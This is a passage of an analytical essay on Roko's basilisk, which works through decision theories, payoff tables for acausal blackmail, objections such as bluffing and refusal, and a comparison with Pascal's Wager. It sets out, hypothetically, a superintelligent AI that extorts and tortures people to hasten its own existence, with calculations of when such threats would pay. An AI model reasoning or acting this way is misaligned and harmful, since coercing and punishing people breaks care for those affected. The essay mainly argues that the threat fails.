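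That last step assumes that Alice is willing to give in. Bob can also read her program, and if she is programmed always to refuse, threatening her gains him nothing and commits him to a pointless punishment. This may be why LessWrong's page says only that Bob can "seemingly" blackmail her. The example shows that a person can threaten someone who lived before him, provided that each knows enough about the other and the victim is willing to give in.

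### Punishing people when it is too late

Ordinary blackmailers have a similar problem to Bob's. Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, observed in a 1959 lecture, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), that threats tend to be somewhat implausible because carrying them out would hurt the person making them or be irrational. For example, if a country has promised to answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, retaliating after the missiles have landed will not save any of its citizens. But if everyone knew that it would not retaliate, its promise would deter nobody.

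Reputation often solves this problem. A government that fails to carry out one threat will have trouble making the next one believable, so even a follower of CDT may have good reason to carry out a threat. Roko's AI has no such reason, because it is a singleton with no rivals to impress, and the people it wanted to influence made their decisions before it existed. It could commit to a harsh policy the moment someone switched it on, but this would not cause anyone to have donated more in 2010. An AI that followed CDT would therefore never punish people for having donated too little.

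When Yudkowsky discussed the basilisk on Reddit in 2014, he called the AI's lack of any reason to punish people the "most blatant obstacle" to it, but he did not think this objection was enough to refute the argument by itself. The objection relies on causal decision theory, under which people should also defect against their own copies in a prisoner's dilemma. Many decision theorists have tried to avoid that conclusion, and Yudkowsky argued that most of their theories also cast doubt on the objection. He had other objections, but on this point he gave Roko's argument more credit than most of its critics have.

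An agent that chooses policies looks at the punishment differently. Suppose the AI can observe whether a person gave or held back, and can then either punish her or leave her alone. It has four possible policies:

| Policy | Effect on someone who predicts it |
|---|---|
| Punish everyone | No reason to give |
| Punish nobody | No reason to give |
| Punish only people who gave | A reason to hold back |
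| Punish only people who held back | A reason to give |

An AI that chose one act at a time would never compare these four policies. If someone had held back, it would see that punishing her was a waste of effort and let her go. An AI that chose between policies would compare how well each one does given that people try to predict its behavior, and it might settle on the last. It would then punish someone who had held back even though it gained nothing by doing so. Similarly, under UDT, the agent in the coin-toss example hands over $100 after losing the toss because a policy of paying does better on average.

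A blackmailer whose threats always succeed never has to carry them out. Armstrong's March 2010 post, *The Blackmail Equation*, describes a stranger who threatens to reveal the Countess of Rectitude's affair with Baron Chastity unless she pays him. If she believes him, she usually pays, and he doesn't have to reveal anything. The blackmailer could even be the Baron, whom the scandal would also ruin, because he would not expect to have to carry out his threat. The AI could not be so confident, because it would be threatening a great many people at once and would have to punish whichever of them refused.

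Nobody could say in 2010 whether an AI following TDT would behave like this. RationalWiki's editors point out that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on the theory puts off the formal statement of the decision procedure because he wanted to add further steps. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* makes the same complaint and adds that nobody knows whether a consistent version is possible. Roko was therefore guessing what the theory would recommend. His guess was reasonable for an agent that expects its victims to give in, but he could not calculate whether the AI would expect that.

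### A game between policies

A small game shows what the threat depends on. A donor has to choose between a policy of giving in to threats and a policy of always refusing. The AI either threatens to punish her if she holds back, and would do so, or makes no threat. The numbers are arbitrary, and the donor's payoff comes first:

| | AI threatens | AI does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Donor gives in to threats | −1, +3 | 0, 0 |
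| Donor always refuses | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the donor gives in, she loses 1 and the AI gains 3. If she refuses and the AI punishes her, she loses 10 and the AI loses 1 in wasted resources. Without a threat, she keeps her money whatever her policy. Ellsberg used a similar game in his lecture, with a victim who resists or complies and a threatener who accepts the result or punishes. Here, though, the AI chooses in advance whether to be the kind of agent that punishes.

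An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. This game has two pure equilibria, in which neither side chooses at random. In one, the AI threatens and the donor gives in. If she refused, she would get −10 instead of −1, and if the AI stopped threatening, it would lose its payoff of 3. In the other, the donor always refuses and the AI does not threaten her. If the AI threatened her, it would get −1 instead of 0, and she would gain nothing by becoming willing to pay.

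The other two combinations are unstable. If the donor is willing to pay but the AI isn't threatening her, the AI would do better to start. If the AI is threatening her and she refuses, she would do better to pay. So a world in which the AI threatens people and they give in is consistent, although critics of the basilisk deny that rational agents would end up there.

Both sides know each other's policies in these equilibria, but a real donor has to decide before the AI exists, and she will not get her money back if it turns out to be harmless. She loses 1 by giving, whatever the AI is like, and an average of 10 × p by holding back, where p is the probability that the AI will punish her for it. She therefore does better to give if p is above 10%. The AI only has to make the punishment plausible enough, as Ellsberg said of threats in general.

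Ten percent is higher than it may sound, because three things have to be true before the AI can punish her: it has to exist, have the policy, and be able to find and hurt her. If she thinks each has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of punishment is 12.5% and she should give. If she thinks each has a 40% chance, it is 6.4% and she should keep her money. Roko's own figure in December 2010 was about one in 500. At those odds, her expected loss from not giving would be 0.02, a fiftieth of her loss from giving.

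The AI could make up for a low probability with a worse punishment. If the probability were one in 500, it would have to threaten her with something more than 500 times as bad as losing the money. This may be one reason retellings of the basilisk so often involve torture that lasts for centuries or forever. Hardly anyone would pay now to avoid a tiny chance of a heavy fine, even though a fine would be a more believable punishment.

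The AI also has a threshold, since it benefits from the threat only if more than a quarter of donors give in. It gains 3 from each donor who gives in and loses 1 by punishing each donor who doesn't, so if q is the share who give in, the threat is worth 3q − (1 − q), or 4q − 1, per donor. If 40 out of 100 donors gave in, the AI would gain 120 from them and lose 60 by punishing the rest. If only 10 gave in, it would gain 30 and lose 90.

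In the 2016 survey of LessWrong users and people on related sites, about a fifth said they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. Whether the AI would have gained from threatening the whole group depends on the payoffs. With some payoffs, it would have lost more than it gained even if everyone who had felt anxious had given in. But if a donation were worth 99 times as much to the AI as it lost by carrying out a punishment, it would gain from the threat as soon as more than 1% of the people threatened gave in. A superintelligence might need very few resources to punish people and might find an earlier start very valuable, so defenders of the argument have some reason to prefer the lower threshold.

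The AI could also do better by threatening only people who believe the argument. Suppose that 1,000 people have heard it, 100 of them believe it, and 60 of the believers give in. If the AI threatens all 1,000, it gains 180 from the people who pay and loses 940 on those who don't. If it threatens only the believers, it still gains 180 but loses just 40. This supports the claim in *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* that the AI would punish only people who knew about the argument and believed it. Roko's version was broader, covering everyone who knew about existential risks and could have donated. On the narrower version, people who find the argument ridiculous are safe, because a policy of punishing them would not have brought in any money.

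### Why a benevolent AI might do it

The obvious objection is that a benevolent AI would not torture anyone. One commenter under *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* wrote that if a project produces an AI willing to torture people to manipulate them, the project has failed to make a friendly AI. Roko's answer to this objection was that the punishment would be unjust, but that a utilitarian would carry it out anyway, without considering whether the victim deserved it.

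It is easy to choose numbers that favour the threat. About 104 people die every minute. If a woman's savings would bring the AI one minute closer, and the AI could prevent all of those deaths, then by keeping her money she lets about 104 people die. Each further minute gained by the threat would count in favour of the policy, and the victims' pain would be one more harm to weigh against the lives saved.

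RationalWiki's editors argue that LessWrong users were unusually willing to think in this way. Yudkowsky had argued on the site that it would be right to torture one person for 50 years if this kept enough people from getting dust specks in their eyes. The editors contrast this with Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, about a happy city that depends on the torture of a single child. They remark that most readers do not come away thinking Omelas is the utopia they want.

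Benevolence also makes the threat harder to justify, however. A selfish AI would count only the resources it spent on the punishment, whereas a utilitarian one would also count the victim's suffering. Suppose the donor's losses in the game are in the same units as the AI's gains. Each donation then does 3 − 1 = 2 units of net good, and each punishment does 10 + 1 = 11 units of harm. The threat does more good than harm only if at least 85% of donors give in. To bring that back down to a quarter, the AI would have to gain 34 units from each donation instead of 3. With 104 lives at stake every minute, it might gain that much or more, but it would still want to use the mildest punishment that worked. Eternal torture would be hard to justify even on utilitarian grounds if a year of misery would have frightened people just as well.

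Roko's answer also assumes that an AI pursuing coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would be a utilitarian. But such an AI would give people what they would want on reflection, which is not the same as maximising total welfare. They might decide that some things are wrong however much good they do. Roko's argument requires at least a serious risk that they would decide otherwise.

Roko thought the risk was serious enough to be a reason to change the AI's goal. As Bensinger explains in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, someone who argues that P implies Q may want others to accept Q, or to reject P because Q is intolerable. Roko wanted people to reject P, which was the plan to build an AI that pursued CEV. He therefore disagreed less than it seems with the commenter who said that an AI willing to torture people would be a failure. Neither wanted such an AI, but Roko feared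 that the Singularity Institute's plan would produce one even if everything went right.

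## The case that the threat fails

Most people who discussed Roko's argument on LessWrong thought it failed, but they rejected different premises. Some of their objections would make the threat fail for everyone, while others would make it fail only for people who are unusually stubborn or who die before the AI arrives.

### Punishing people too late

According to LessWrong, commenters in 2010 saw no reason for the AI to carry out its threat once people had either contributed or not. This objection holds that the AI chooses single acts rather than policies. The usual reply is that the objection assumes causal decision theory (CDT), and that an AI following timeless decision theory (TDT) might punish people anyway.

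The reply is correct, but it shows only that some possible AIs would have a reason to punish people. The argument works only if the AI that people actually build is one of them. An AI that began with CDT might rewrite itself so that it always carried out its threats, but it would do so only to influence people whose predictions came after the rewrite. It would have no reason to extend its new policy to donors in 2010.

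An AI can learn about TDT without following it, just as a student can learn about Stoicism without becoming a Stoic. So even if an AI learns TDT before it becomes powerful, as some people who worry about the basilisk expect, it won't necessarily follow the theory.

If the AI had rivals, it might also punish people to protect its reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article on s-risks.org, gives the example of mafia members, who can gain respect by carrying out their threats, but predicts that carrying out a threat would damage the threatener's reputation more often than not. Other AIs might be reluctant to deal with one that had tortured people for not donating.

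### The AI could bluff

An AI that wants donations benefits when people believe it will punish them, but not from the punishment itself. Yudkowsky made this objection on Reddit in 2014, comparing the AI to a player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. That player does best by convincing the other player that he will cooperate if she does, and then defecting. For the AI, defecting would mean letting people believe the threat and then not torturing anyone.

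In the policy game, the donor could see whether the AI would really punish her. Suppose instead that she has heard of the threat but cannot see the AI's policy. She gives or holds back, and the AI later either punishes the people who held back or lets them go. With the same payoffs as before, and the donor's first:

| | AI punishes people who held back | AI lets them go |
|---|---|---|
| Donor gives | −1, +3 | −1, +3 |
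| Donor holds back | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

The AI never does worse by punishing no one, and it does better if even one person has not given. If 40 out of 100 potential donors give, the AI gains 120 by bluffing, but only 60 if it punishes the others. A potential donor who works this out will expect a bluff and keep her money. A sincere threat would leave the AI no worse off than a bluff only if everyone gave, and not everyone has.

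A defender of the basilisk can answer that the AI's policy might make some difference to what people expect. Suppose that 40 of 100 potential donors would give to a bluffing AI and that a larger number, n, would give to a sincere one, which punishes those who don't give. If the AI gains 3 units from each donation and loses 1 from each punishment, being sincere is worth 3n − (100 − n) and bluffing is worth 120, so the AI should be sincere only if n is more than 55. At least 16 of the 100 would therefore have to give because they could tell that the AI was not bluffing. But if each donation were worth 99 units, one such donor would be enough.

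The objection therefore depends on whether anyone can tell an AI that will punish people from one that won't. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried. Roko certainly didn't, since he could have written the same post whether or not the eventual AI was going to punish people, and his readers had no code to inspect. The premise that some people can predict the AI's policy was false in 2010, unless general reasoning about superintelligences was enough to predict it.

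Some worried people think a rough idea of the AI's preferences is enough to make the threat credible. Someone who cannot predict a chess program's moves can still be confident that it would usually rather lose a pawn than a queen. In the same way, they argue, a person can expect an AI to want to exist and to use threats to bring that about. But a chess player knows the rules that make a queen valuable. A donor can work out why the AI would want her to expect punishment, but by the same reasoning it would rather not go to the trouble of punishing her. That reasoning gives her no way to tell whether the AI is sincere or bluffing.

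This standard of knowledge would also rule out much acausal cooperation. Yudkowsky accepted that, since in his theory the players in a prisoner's dilemma have to know certain things about each other before they can cooperate. Two AIs that both wanted to cooperate might work hard to make themselves understood, but a blackmailer's victim has no reason to make that effort, because understanding the blackmailer better would only give him a motive to carry out his threat.

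### Refusing to pay

Even if a donor could read the AI's policy, she might refuse to give in. Yudkowsky argued that a well-designed Alice, the donor in LessWrong's example, would commit to resisting Bob's blackmail but still accept trades that benefited them both. If enough people did the same, foreseeing the punishment would not make them give more, so the AI would have no reason to threaten them.

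A donor who refuses to give in to threats has to know what counts as one. If she stops paying her mortgage, the bank will repossess her house to recover its money, and it would do so even if the prospect of repossession had never frightened anyone into paying. A blackmailer, by contrast, loses by carrying out his threat and plans to do it only to influence his victim.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through an example they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She writes a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself, so she runs it only if she predicts the victim will pay.

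A victim who follows CDT pays, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. A victim who follows functional decision theory (FDT) compares people who would pay, who lose $1,000, with people who would refuse, who never hear from the blackmailer if her predictions are perfect. So the FDT agent refuses, even after receiving the letter.

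If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, the FDT agent's answer depends on how often. Suppose she wrongly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is still less than paying. Above 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, so the FDT agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, apparently a slip for 0.11%.)

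FDT therefore doesn't tell people to refuse all blackmail. In the policy game, refusing is the better policy only if the AI punishes fewer than 10% of the people who refuse, and a worse punishment would lower that threshold. If the AI punished everyone who refused, refusing would be the worse policy.

The AI might have trouble telling which people it had been pointless to threaten. Bank records would show that a woman gave nothing, but not whether she refused on principle, disbelieved the argument or never got round to donating. The AI would have to know her mind well to tell which.

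Refusal works better if many people do it together. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten FDT agents who can each spend $1,000 to vote and will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Each one votes because she knows that the others reason as she does. Donors who thought alike could refuse in the same way. In the policy game, threatening donors stops being profitable once three quarters of them refuse.

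### What nobody has proved

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) discusses a stranger kind of blackmail. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she either has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying is therefore a sure sign that her house is safe.

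Paying the letter writer doesn't make the house any safer. If 1% of houses have termites, people who would pay lose an average of $10,990, while people who would refuse lose an average of $10,000. Functional decision theory and causal decision theory both recommend refusing. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, recommends paying. The example is a warning to anyone who gives money because their generosity feels like evidence that they are safe. But the letter writer doesn't cause the termites, so the example doesn't show how to deal with a blackmailer who will hurt people himself.

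Philosophers took this work seriously enough for The Journal of Philosophy to publish a version of the paper by Levinstein and Soares (2020). The work still falls well short of proving that agents following logical decision theories always resist blackmail. As Soares and Levinstein acknowledge, FDT lacks both an account of what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different output and a full theory of when two algorithms are similar. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they do not know whether FDT is the best decision theory, or even how to define "best".

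In "Functional Decision Theory", Yudkowsky and Soares write that they know of no "fair" problem in which functional decision theory (FDT) does worse than its rivals. A fair problem is roughly one in which an agent's reward depends on what she does and not on which theory she follows, though they have no formal definition. Their Mechanical Blackmail example also assumes that the blackmailer acts on her prediction of what the victim will do, so it doesn't cover an AI that decided to punish everyone regardless.

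### The critics of functional decision theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he describes a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who knows she will never face a similar situation again. "Of course you should pay!" Schwarz writes. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but she is already being blackmailed. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

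In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme example, called Bomb. A woman must choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who is now dead put the bomb there because she expected the woman to choose the right box. Only one in a trillion trillion of her predictions is wrong. Under FDT, the woman should take the bomb, because people who would take the left box almost always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill thinks that when someone knows exactly what each option will bring, she should take the better one, and that a theory that implies otherwise is wrong.

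Another of Schwarz's examples is closer to the basilisk. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children and be miserable. Roko's AI would also be giving something up to bring about an existence it already had. If Schwarz is right that the man would be making a mistake, so would the AI.

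Proving the AI irrational would not make anyone safe, however. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes rational choices from useful dispositions. He argues that a person may be better off being disposed to refuse blackmail, but that once she faces it, paying is rational. He treats how to program an AI as a separate question. That question is the important one for the basilisk, since an AI programmed to follow FDT would do so whether or not philosophers considered it rational.

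A donor would be worst off if she followed causal decision theory and the AI followed a logical decision theory. The AI could be willing to punish her after the event, and she would be willing to pay to avoid the punishment.

She could still resist without changing her decision theory. Schwarz suggests that a very proud CDT agent might prefer ruin to submission. In the policy game, the donor loses 1 if she gives in and 10 if she is punished, so she would refuse if the humiliation of giving in felt worse to her than losing another 9. This attitude is common in people and may have evolved because it deters bullies. But few people are proud enough to prefer centuries of torture to giving in.

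MacAskill also doubts that FDT gives definite answers. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and that English people tend to take both. Such a predictor isn't running the player's algorithm, so FDT seems to treat the prediction as a mere correlation and to recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. Similarly, if an AI judged dead donors by their nationality and income, their refusal would not be linked to its decision in the way FDT requires.

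Even the idea of two things running the same algorithm may be unclear. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows it. It might be calculating something different, or the minus sign might mean "positive" in that country. He concludes that there is no fact of the matter about which it is doing. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay replied that the calculators run the same algorithm with different labels, and that philosophers have proposed ways of deciding such questions. Even if the commenter is right about calculators, that would not explain how a donor's thoughts about a superintelligence are related to the superintelligence.

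*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a compromise. If a near-perfect predictor will demand $100 only from people who would pay, everyone agrees that it is worth committing in advance to refuse. The post proposes one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. People who made this commitment would act much like followers of FDT, without having to claim that refusing is rational at the time. The post accepts that they would have to take the bomb in MacAskill's example, and leaves open whether a human could actually do it.

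The compromise applies fairly well to the basilisk because the AI does not exist yet. If the AI can recognise people who would never have given in, and will leave them alone, a donor can protect herself by becoming one of them now. Even CDT would recommend this, because her commitment would come before the AI's decision and could influence it.

### Who commits first

If a donor can benefit from committing to refuse whatever the AI does, the AI can likewise benefit from committing to punish refusers, whether or not the threat would sway them. A donor who learns of the AI's commitment does best to pay. But if she commits first and the AI learns of it, the AI does best to leave her alone. If both commit without taking account of the other, she refuses and it punishes her, which is the worst result for both.

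Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has called this the commitment races problem. Each side has an incentive to commit early, before thinking carefully about the other, because an agent that understands its opponent's commitment may have to give way to it. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks intelligent agents will naturally avoid carrying out threats. A commenter under Mikhail Samin's *How to Give in to Threats without Incentivizing Them* pointed out that the threatener and the target face the same choice, so an argument that one of them should stand firm seems to apply equally to the other.

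Possible victims might break the tie in their favor by agreeing to refuse together, which would make threats less profitable. But a superintelligence might break it the other way, because it would be far better than a human at predicting its opponent and at binding itself. Samin thinks it should not matter who moves first, because a sensible agent can ignore a commitment that someone made only to influence it. Another commenter asked whether he would stand his ground in front of a rolling boulder. Samin answered that he would get out of the way of a natural boulder, but not one that somebody had rolled at him because they expected him to move. An AI might therefore benefit from looking like a natural boulder, and its victims would have to see through the disguise.

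Ignorance gives humans some protection, because a person who knows nothing about the AI's commitments cannot give in to them. An AI that won the race therefore could not have used its victory to influence donors in 2010.

### Giving in some of the time

Samin himself proposes giving in to threats just rarely enough that making them isn't worthwhile, an idea he takes from a story by Yudkowsky. He explains it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6 for himself and offers her $4.

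If the responder always accepted $4 out of $10, the proposer would keep $6 and have every reason to make the same offer again. If she always refused, they would both get nothing. Samin suggests that she accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages just under 5/6 × $6 = $5, so he would have done better to make a fair offer. She averages about $3.33. If he demanded $9, she would accept with a probability just under 5/9, so he would again average just under $5.

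The same method works for threats if the victim knows what the threatener stands to gain and lose. In the policy game, the threat is unprofitable as long as the donor gives in less than 25% of the time. If the threatener gained 99 times as much from a donation as it lost by punishing, that limit would fall to 1%.

Nobody knows what a superintelligence's payoffs would be, and Samin advises anyone who knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs not to give in. The method is useful for haggling, and perhaps for AIs that can inspect each other, but applying it to the basilisk again results in refusal.

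### An AI with humane goals

Yudkowsky objected that torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values, so it would be wrong to call Roko's AI "friendly" or "utilitarian". His objection to "friendly" is stronger, because a strict utilitarian might well torture people, but an AI pursuing coherent extrapolated volition need not be a strict utilitarian.

According to this objection, a benevolent AI would not think the extra donations worth the suffering, even if it had the power and the opportunity to make the threat work. The AI was also supposed to follow humanity's wishes, including those of the people it threatened, who would presumably object.

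Humane people do threaten one another. Governments fine people who do not pay their taxes and imprison people who commit crimes, and most citizens approve. An AI with humane goals might approve of some penalty for people who could have prevented a catastrophe and did nothing. But governments announce their laws before they enforce them, and humane governments do not torture people for giving too little to charity. A mild penalty that nobody knew about would not have raised any money.

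If people expected a humane AI to be merciful, even a bluff would fail. They could have some idea that it would be merciful without reading its source code, because the prediction would rest on what human beings value. Their confidence should depend on whether the engineers had succeeded in giving it humane goals, a hard problem that nobody had solved when Roko wrote.

The objection does not apply to AIs with other goals. An AI that cared nothing for people would have no moral reason not to torture them. But it would still have to make its threat credible, and people would need some reason to think it was the AI they should be helping.

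### Whether the victim would be the same person

If a copy of a dead person would be somebody else, the AI cannot carry out its threat against anyone who dies before it is built. People who think a mind is a pattern that can survive copying have no reason to accept this objection.

The usual answer is that a person deciding whether to give might already be in a simulation. If the AI ran 99 simulations of each donor, only one in 100 people making that decision would be the original, and anyone who expected the simulations to end in torture would have good reason to give.

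Bentham's Bulldog rejects a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. He writes that he knows he is conscious, while the predictor's simulation need not be. He adds that if he were the simulation, he would have no selfish reason to care how much money the person outside it received. The first point applies to the basilisk only if the AI can predict people without creating conscious copies. The second is weaker here because the AI threatens the simulated person herself.

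A bigger problem is that Roko's AI would run its simulations after the original donors had made their decisions. In Stuart Armstrong's story about the AI in the box, the AI makes its threat while Dave can still release it. Torturing a simulated donor could not get any more money from the real one, so Roko's AI would have the same reason to bluff as before. A donor would believe that she is probably in a simulation that will end in torture only if she already believed that the AI carries out its threats.

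A kind person might also give money to save the copy, even if she was sure the copy was somebody else. Roko's intended victims already gave to charity, so they may have been unusually open to that appeal. Most people probably are not, and a president who received a message threatening a billion simulated people would be more likely to treat it as a security matter than to pay.

### Whether the worry is reasonable now

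People have continued to fear the basilisk long after most of these objections became available. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, wrote that LessWrong's moderators heard from a worried new user about once a month. In the discussions of 2025 and 2026, people who were afraid had often read the standard replies and found gaps in them. Some asked for one clear reason not to worry that would hold no matter how much they had already thought about the basilisk.

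One common reply is that acausal extortion works only on people who choose to let it influence them. Few people do, so an AI has little to gain by attempting it. This does not reassure an anxious person who fears that she is one of the exceptions. She may think the AI will single her out because she has spent so many hours on the subject.

Accurate knowledge of the AI would make a person a better target for its threats, but worrying does not provide that knowledge. She could spend a year imagining a superintelligence without learning anything about whether the real one would carry out its threats. The AI could know this about her, so it would have no more reason to punish her than to punish someone who had dismissed the argument.

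Others doubt that her help would be worth extorting. If her donation would make almost no difference to when or whether the AI existed, the AI would gain almost nothing by threatening her. The reply is that a superintelligence might care about tiny changes in the odds because it could have a whole universe to gain. That is possible, but the same donation might make a different AI less likely, and that AI would have just as much to lose. Pascal's Wager raises a similar question, since there are many possible gods just as there are many possible AIs.

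One version of the fear needs no acausal reasoning. People might help build a cruel AI because they expected others to build it anyway and wanted to avoid its punishment. They would be in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since all of them would be better off if nobody built it. But they would first have to settle on building an AI that punishes people who did not help, when they could build some other AI or none. If someone were about to build such a machine, the sensible response would be to stop them, as with any other dangerous machine.

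Some writers also hope that advanced AIs would adopt a norm against extortion, because carrying out threats wastes resources they could otherwise share. Others answer that such a norm might protect only the AIs, much as human laws do not protect bacteria. Nobody has evidence either way, so this hope is not a reliable reassurance for a frightened person.

The objection about bluffing and knowledge is enough to defeat Roko's argument. If nobody's decision to give depends on what the AI would really do, punishing people brings in no extra money, whether the AI follows causal or functional decision theory and however much it wants to exist. Engineers who could inspect a nearly finished AI might one day know enough for a threat to work on them, but they could also decline to finish it.

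The objection that the punishment would come too late to influence anyone works only if the AI follows causal decision theory. The objection that the AI would have humane goals works only if its designers succeed in giving it such goals. Refusing to pay protects people only if the AI can tell that they would refuse, or if so many refuse that it gives up threatening anyone. If a simulated copy of a person would not be that person, the threat also fails for people who die before the AI arrives.

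## How far it resembles Pascal's Wager

None of the objections to Roko's argument proves that the AI could never punish anyone. A frightened person can accept that punishment is very unlikely and still want to pay something to avoid the risk of centuries of torture. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning in the seventeenth century to argue that people should live as if God exists. Roko compared the two arguments in 2020, and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* describes the basilisk as a futurist version of the wager that could lead people to fund the development of AI.

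### Pascal's argument

Pascal's Wager comes from a note headed "Infinite—nothing" in Pascal's unfinished *Pensées*. The philosopher Ian Hacking described the manuscript as two pieces of paper with handwriting "going in all directions", and readers still disagree about parts of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pascal's Wager*, Alan Hájek finds three main arguments in the note and a possible fourth.

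Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, but that people have to bet on it anyway by the way they live. In his first argument, people who bet on God gain everything if they are right and "lose nothing" if they are wrong. He then imagines an opponent objecting that the stake may be too high. The objection is reasonable, since a religious life takes time and rules out some pleasures.

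Pascal answers that the size of the stake doesn't matter if the prize is infinite. This is the argument that philosophers usually call the Wager. Hájek sets it out in a table, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Bet against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be finite payoffs. Betting on God is worth p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁, which is infinite as long as p is above zero. Betting against God is worth p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. Anyone who wants the best average result should therefore bet on God, whether she puts the chance that he exists at one in two or one in a trillion. The argument fails only for a strict atheist, who puts the chance at zero.

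Pascal knew that people cannot believe something just by deciding to. He advised unbelievers to behave like believers, by taking holy water and having masses said, until they came to believe.

### The basilisk in the same table

Suppose that giving money costs a person 1, that the AI's punishment would cost her 10,000, and that there is a 0.1% chance of an AI that punishes people who held back:

| | Such an AI comes to exist | It does not |
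|---|---|---|
| Give | −1 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10,000 | 0 |

Her expected loss is 0.1% × 10,000 = 10 if she holds back and 1 if she gives, so giving looks like the better choice, even though she would waste her money 999 times out of 1,000.

Roko's basilisk clearly resembles Pascal's Wager. Both arguments ask for a small sacrifice to avoid a vast possible loss, and neither requires the person to think the loss is likely. Neither offers any evidence that God exists or that the AI ever will. *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, an article on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, compares the basilisk to the deal that most religions offer, in which a benevolent superintelligence tortures anyone who doesn't support its agenda. The comparison is unfair to many religions, but it explains why so many readers find Roko's argument familiar.

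### How the AI differs from Pascal's God

Pascal's Wager depends on an infinite reward for believing in God if God exists, but the basilisk offers donors no comparable reward. A donor who escapes punishment has still lost her money, and Roko expected even people who had ignored existential risk to enjoy the AI's world of plenty.

Philosophers disagree about how bad Pascal thought the outcome would be for unbelievers if God exists. He calls it "misery" and later mentions hell. Michael Martin treats it as an infinite loss. Jordan Howard Sobel treats it as a finite one, which fits Pascal's remark that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect. The Wager works even if nothing terrible happens to unbelievers, but without the punishment nobody would have a selfish reason to do what the basilisk wants. Pascal also disapproved of frightening people into faith. In a note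 printed in *Selections from Pascal's Pensées*, he wrote that force and threats put terror into people's minds and hearts instead of religion.

Hájek's calculation assumes that a person's choice has no effect on whether God exists. But the AI will exist only if people build it, so if everyone refused to help, there would be no AI to punish them. One small donor has so little influence that the table is still roughly right for her. But her money makes the AI slightly more likely, and other people will suffer if it is built.

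A moral objection to the Wager is stronger against the basilisk. The philosopher Terence Penelhum argued that people who take Pascal's bet become complicit in an immoral plan that denies eternal happiness to honest unbelievers. Philip Quinn replied that God may do special favours for believers as long as he treats everyone else justly. Quinn's reply doesn't defend someone who funds the basilisk, because she would be helping to pay for an AI that tortures the people it doesn't favour.

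Pascal's argument also works whatever God's reasons are for treating people as he does, whereas the AI has no reason to threaten people who will ignore the threat. The 0.1% in the table, unlike the chance that a coin will land heads, therefore depends partly on how people respond to the threat.

People who have never heard of the basilisk are safe from it, whereas Pascal thought that nobody could avoid betting on God. Many Christians feel obliged to tell others about their religion, but someone who believed Roko's argument would be kinder to keep quiet. Sci Phi Journal's *Roko's Wager* (2022), a work of fiction, calls this "a kind of reverse-evangelism".

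The AI would be easier to satisfy than God in one respect. The philosopher William James suspected that God might refuse to reward people who had cultivated faith only for the prize, but a donation made out of fear buys as much computing power as any other. But Pascal promised that believers would be better off in this life too, because they would become humble, generous and truthful, whereas Roko had complained that altruism made his own life worse.

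### Finite punishments

The AI's punishment would probably be finite, because a machine with limited energy could simulate only so many years of torture. With the numbers above, giving is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of punishment is more than 0.01%. Someone who thought the chance was one in a billion should keep her money, although Pascal would still tell her to bet on God at the same odds.

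Finite stakes avoid some of the Wager's paradoxes. Hájek and Antony Duff have both pointed out that, on Pascal's assumptions, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on God has the same expected value as betting on God outright, because half of infinity is still infinity. Hájek adds that the same is true of betting on God only if one's lottery ticket wins, or even of going for a hamburger, as long as there is some chance of ending up a believer afterwards.

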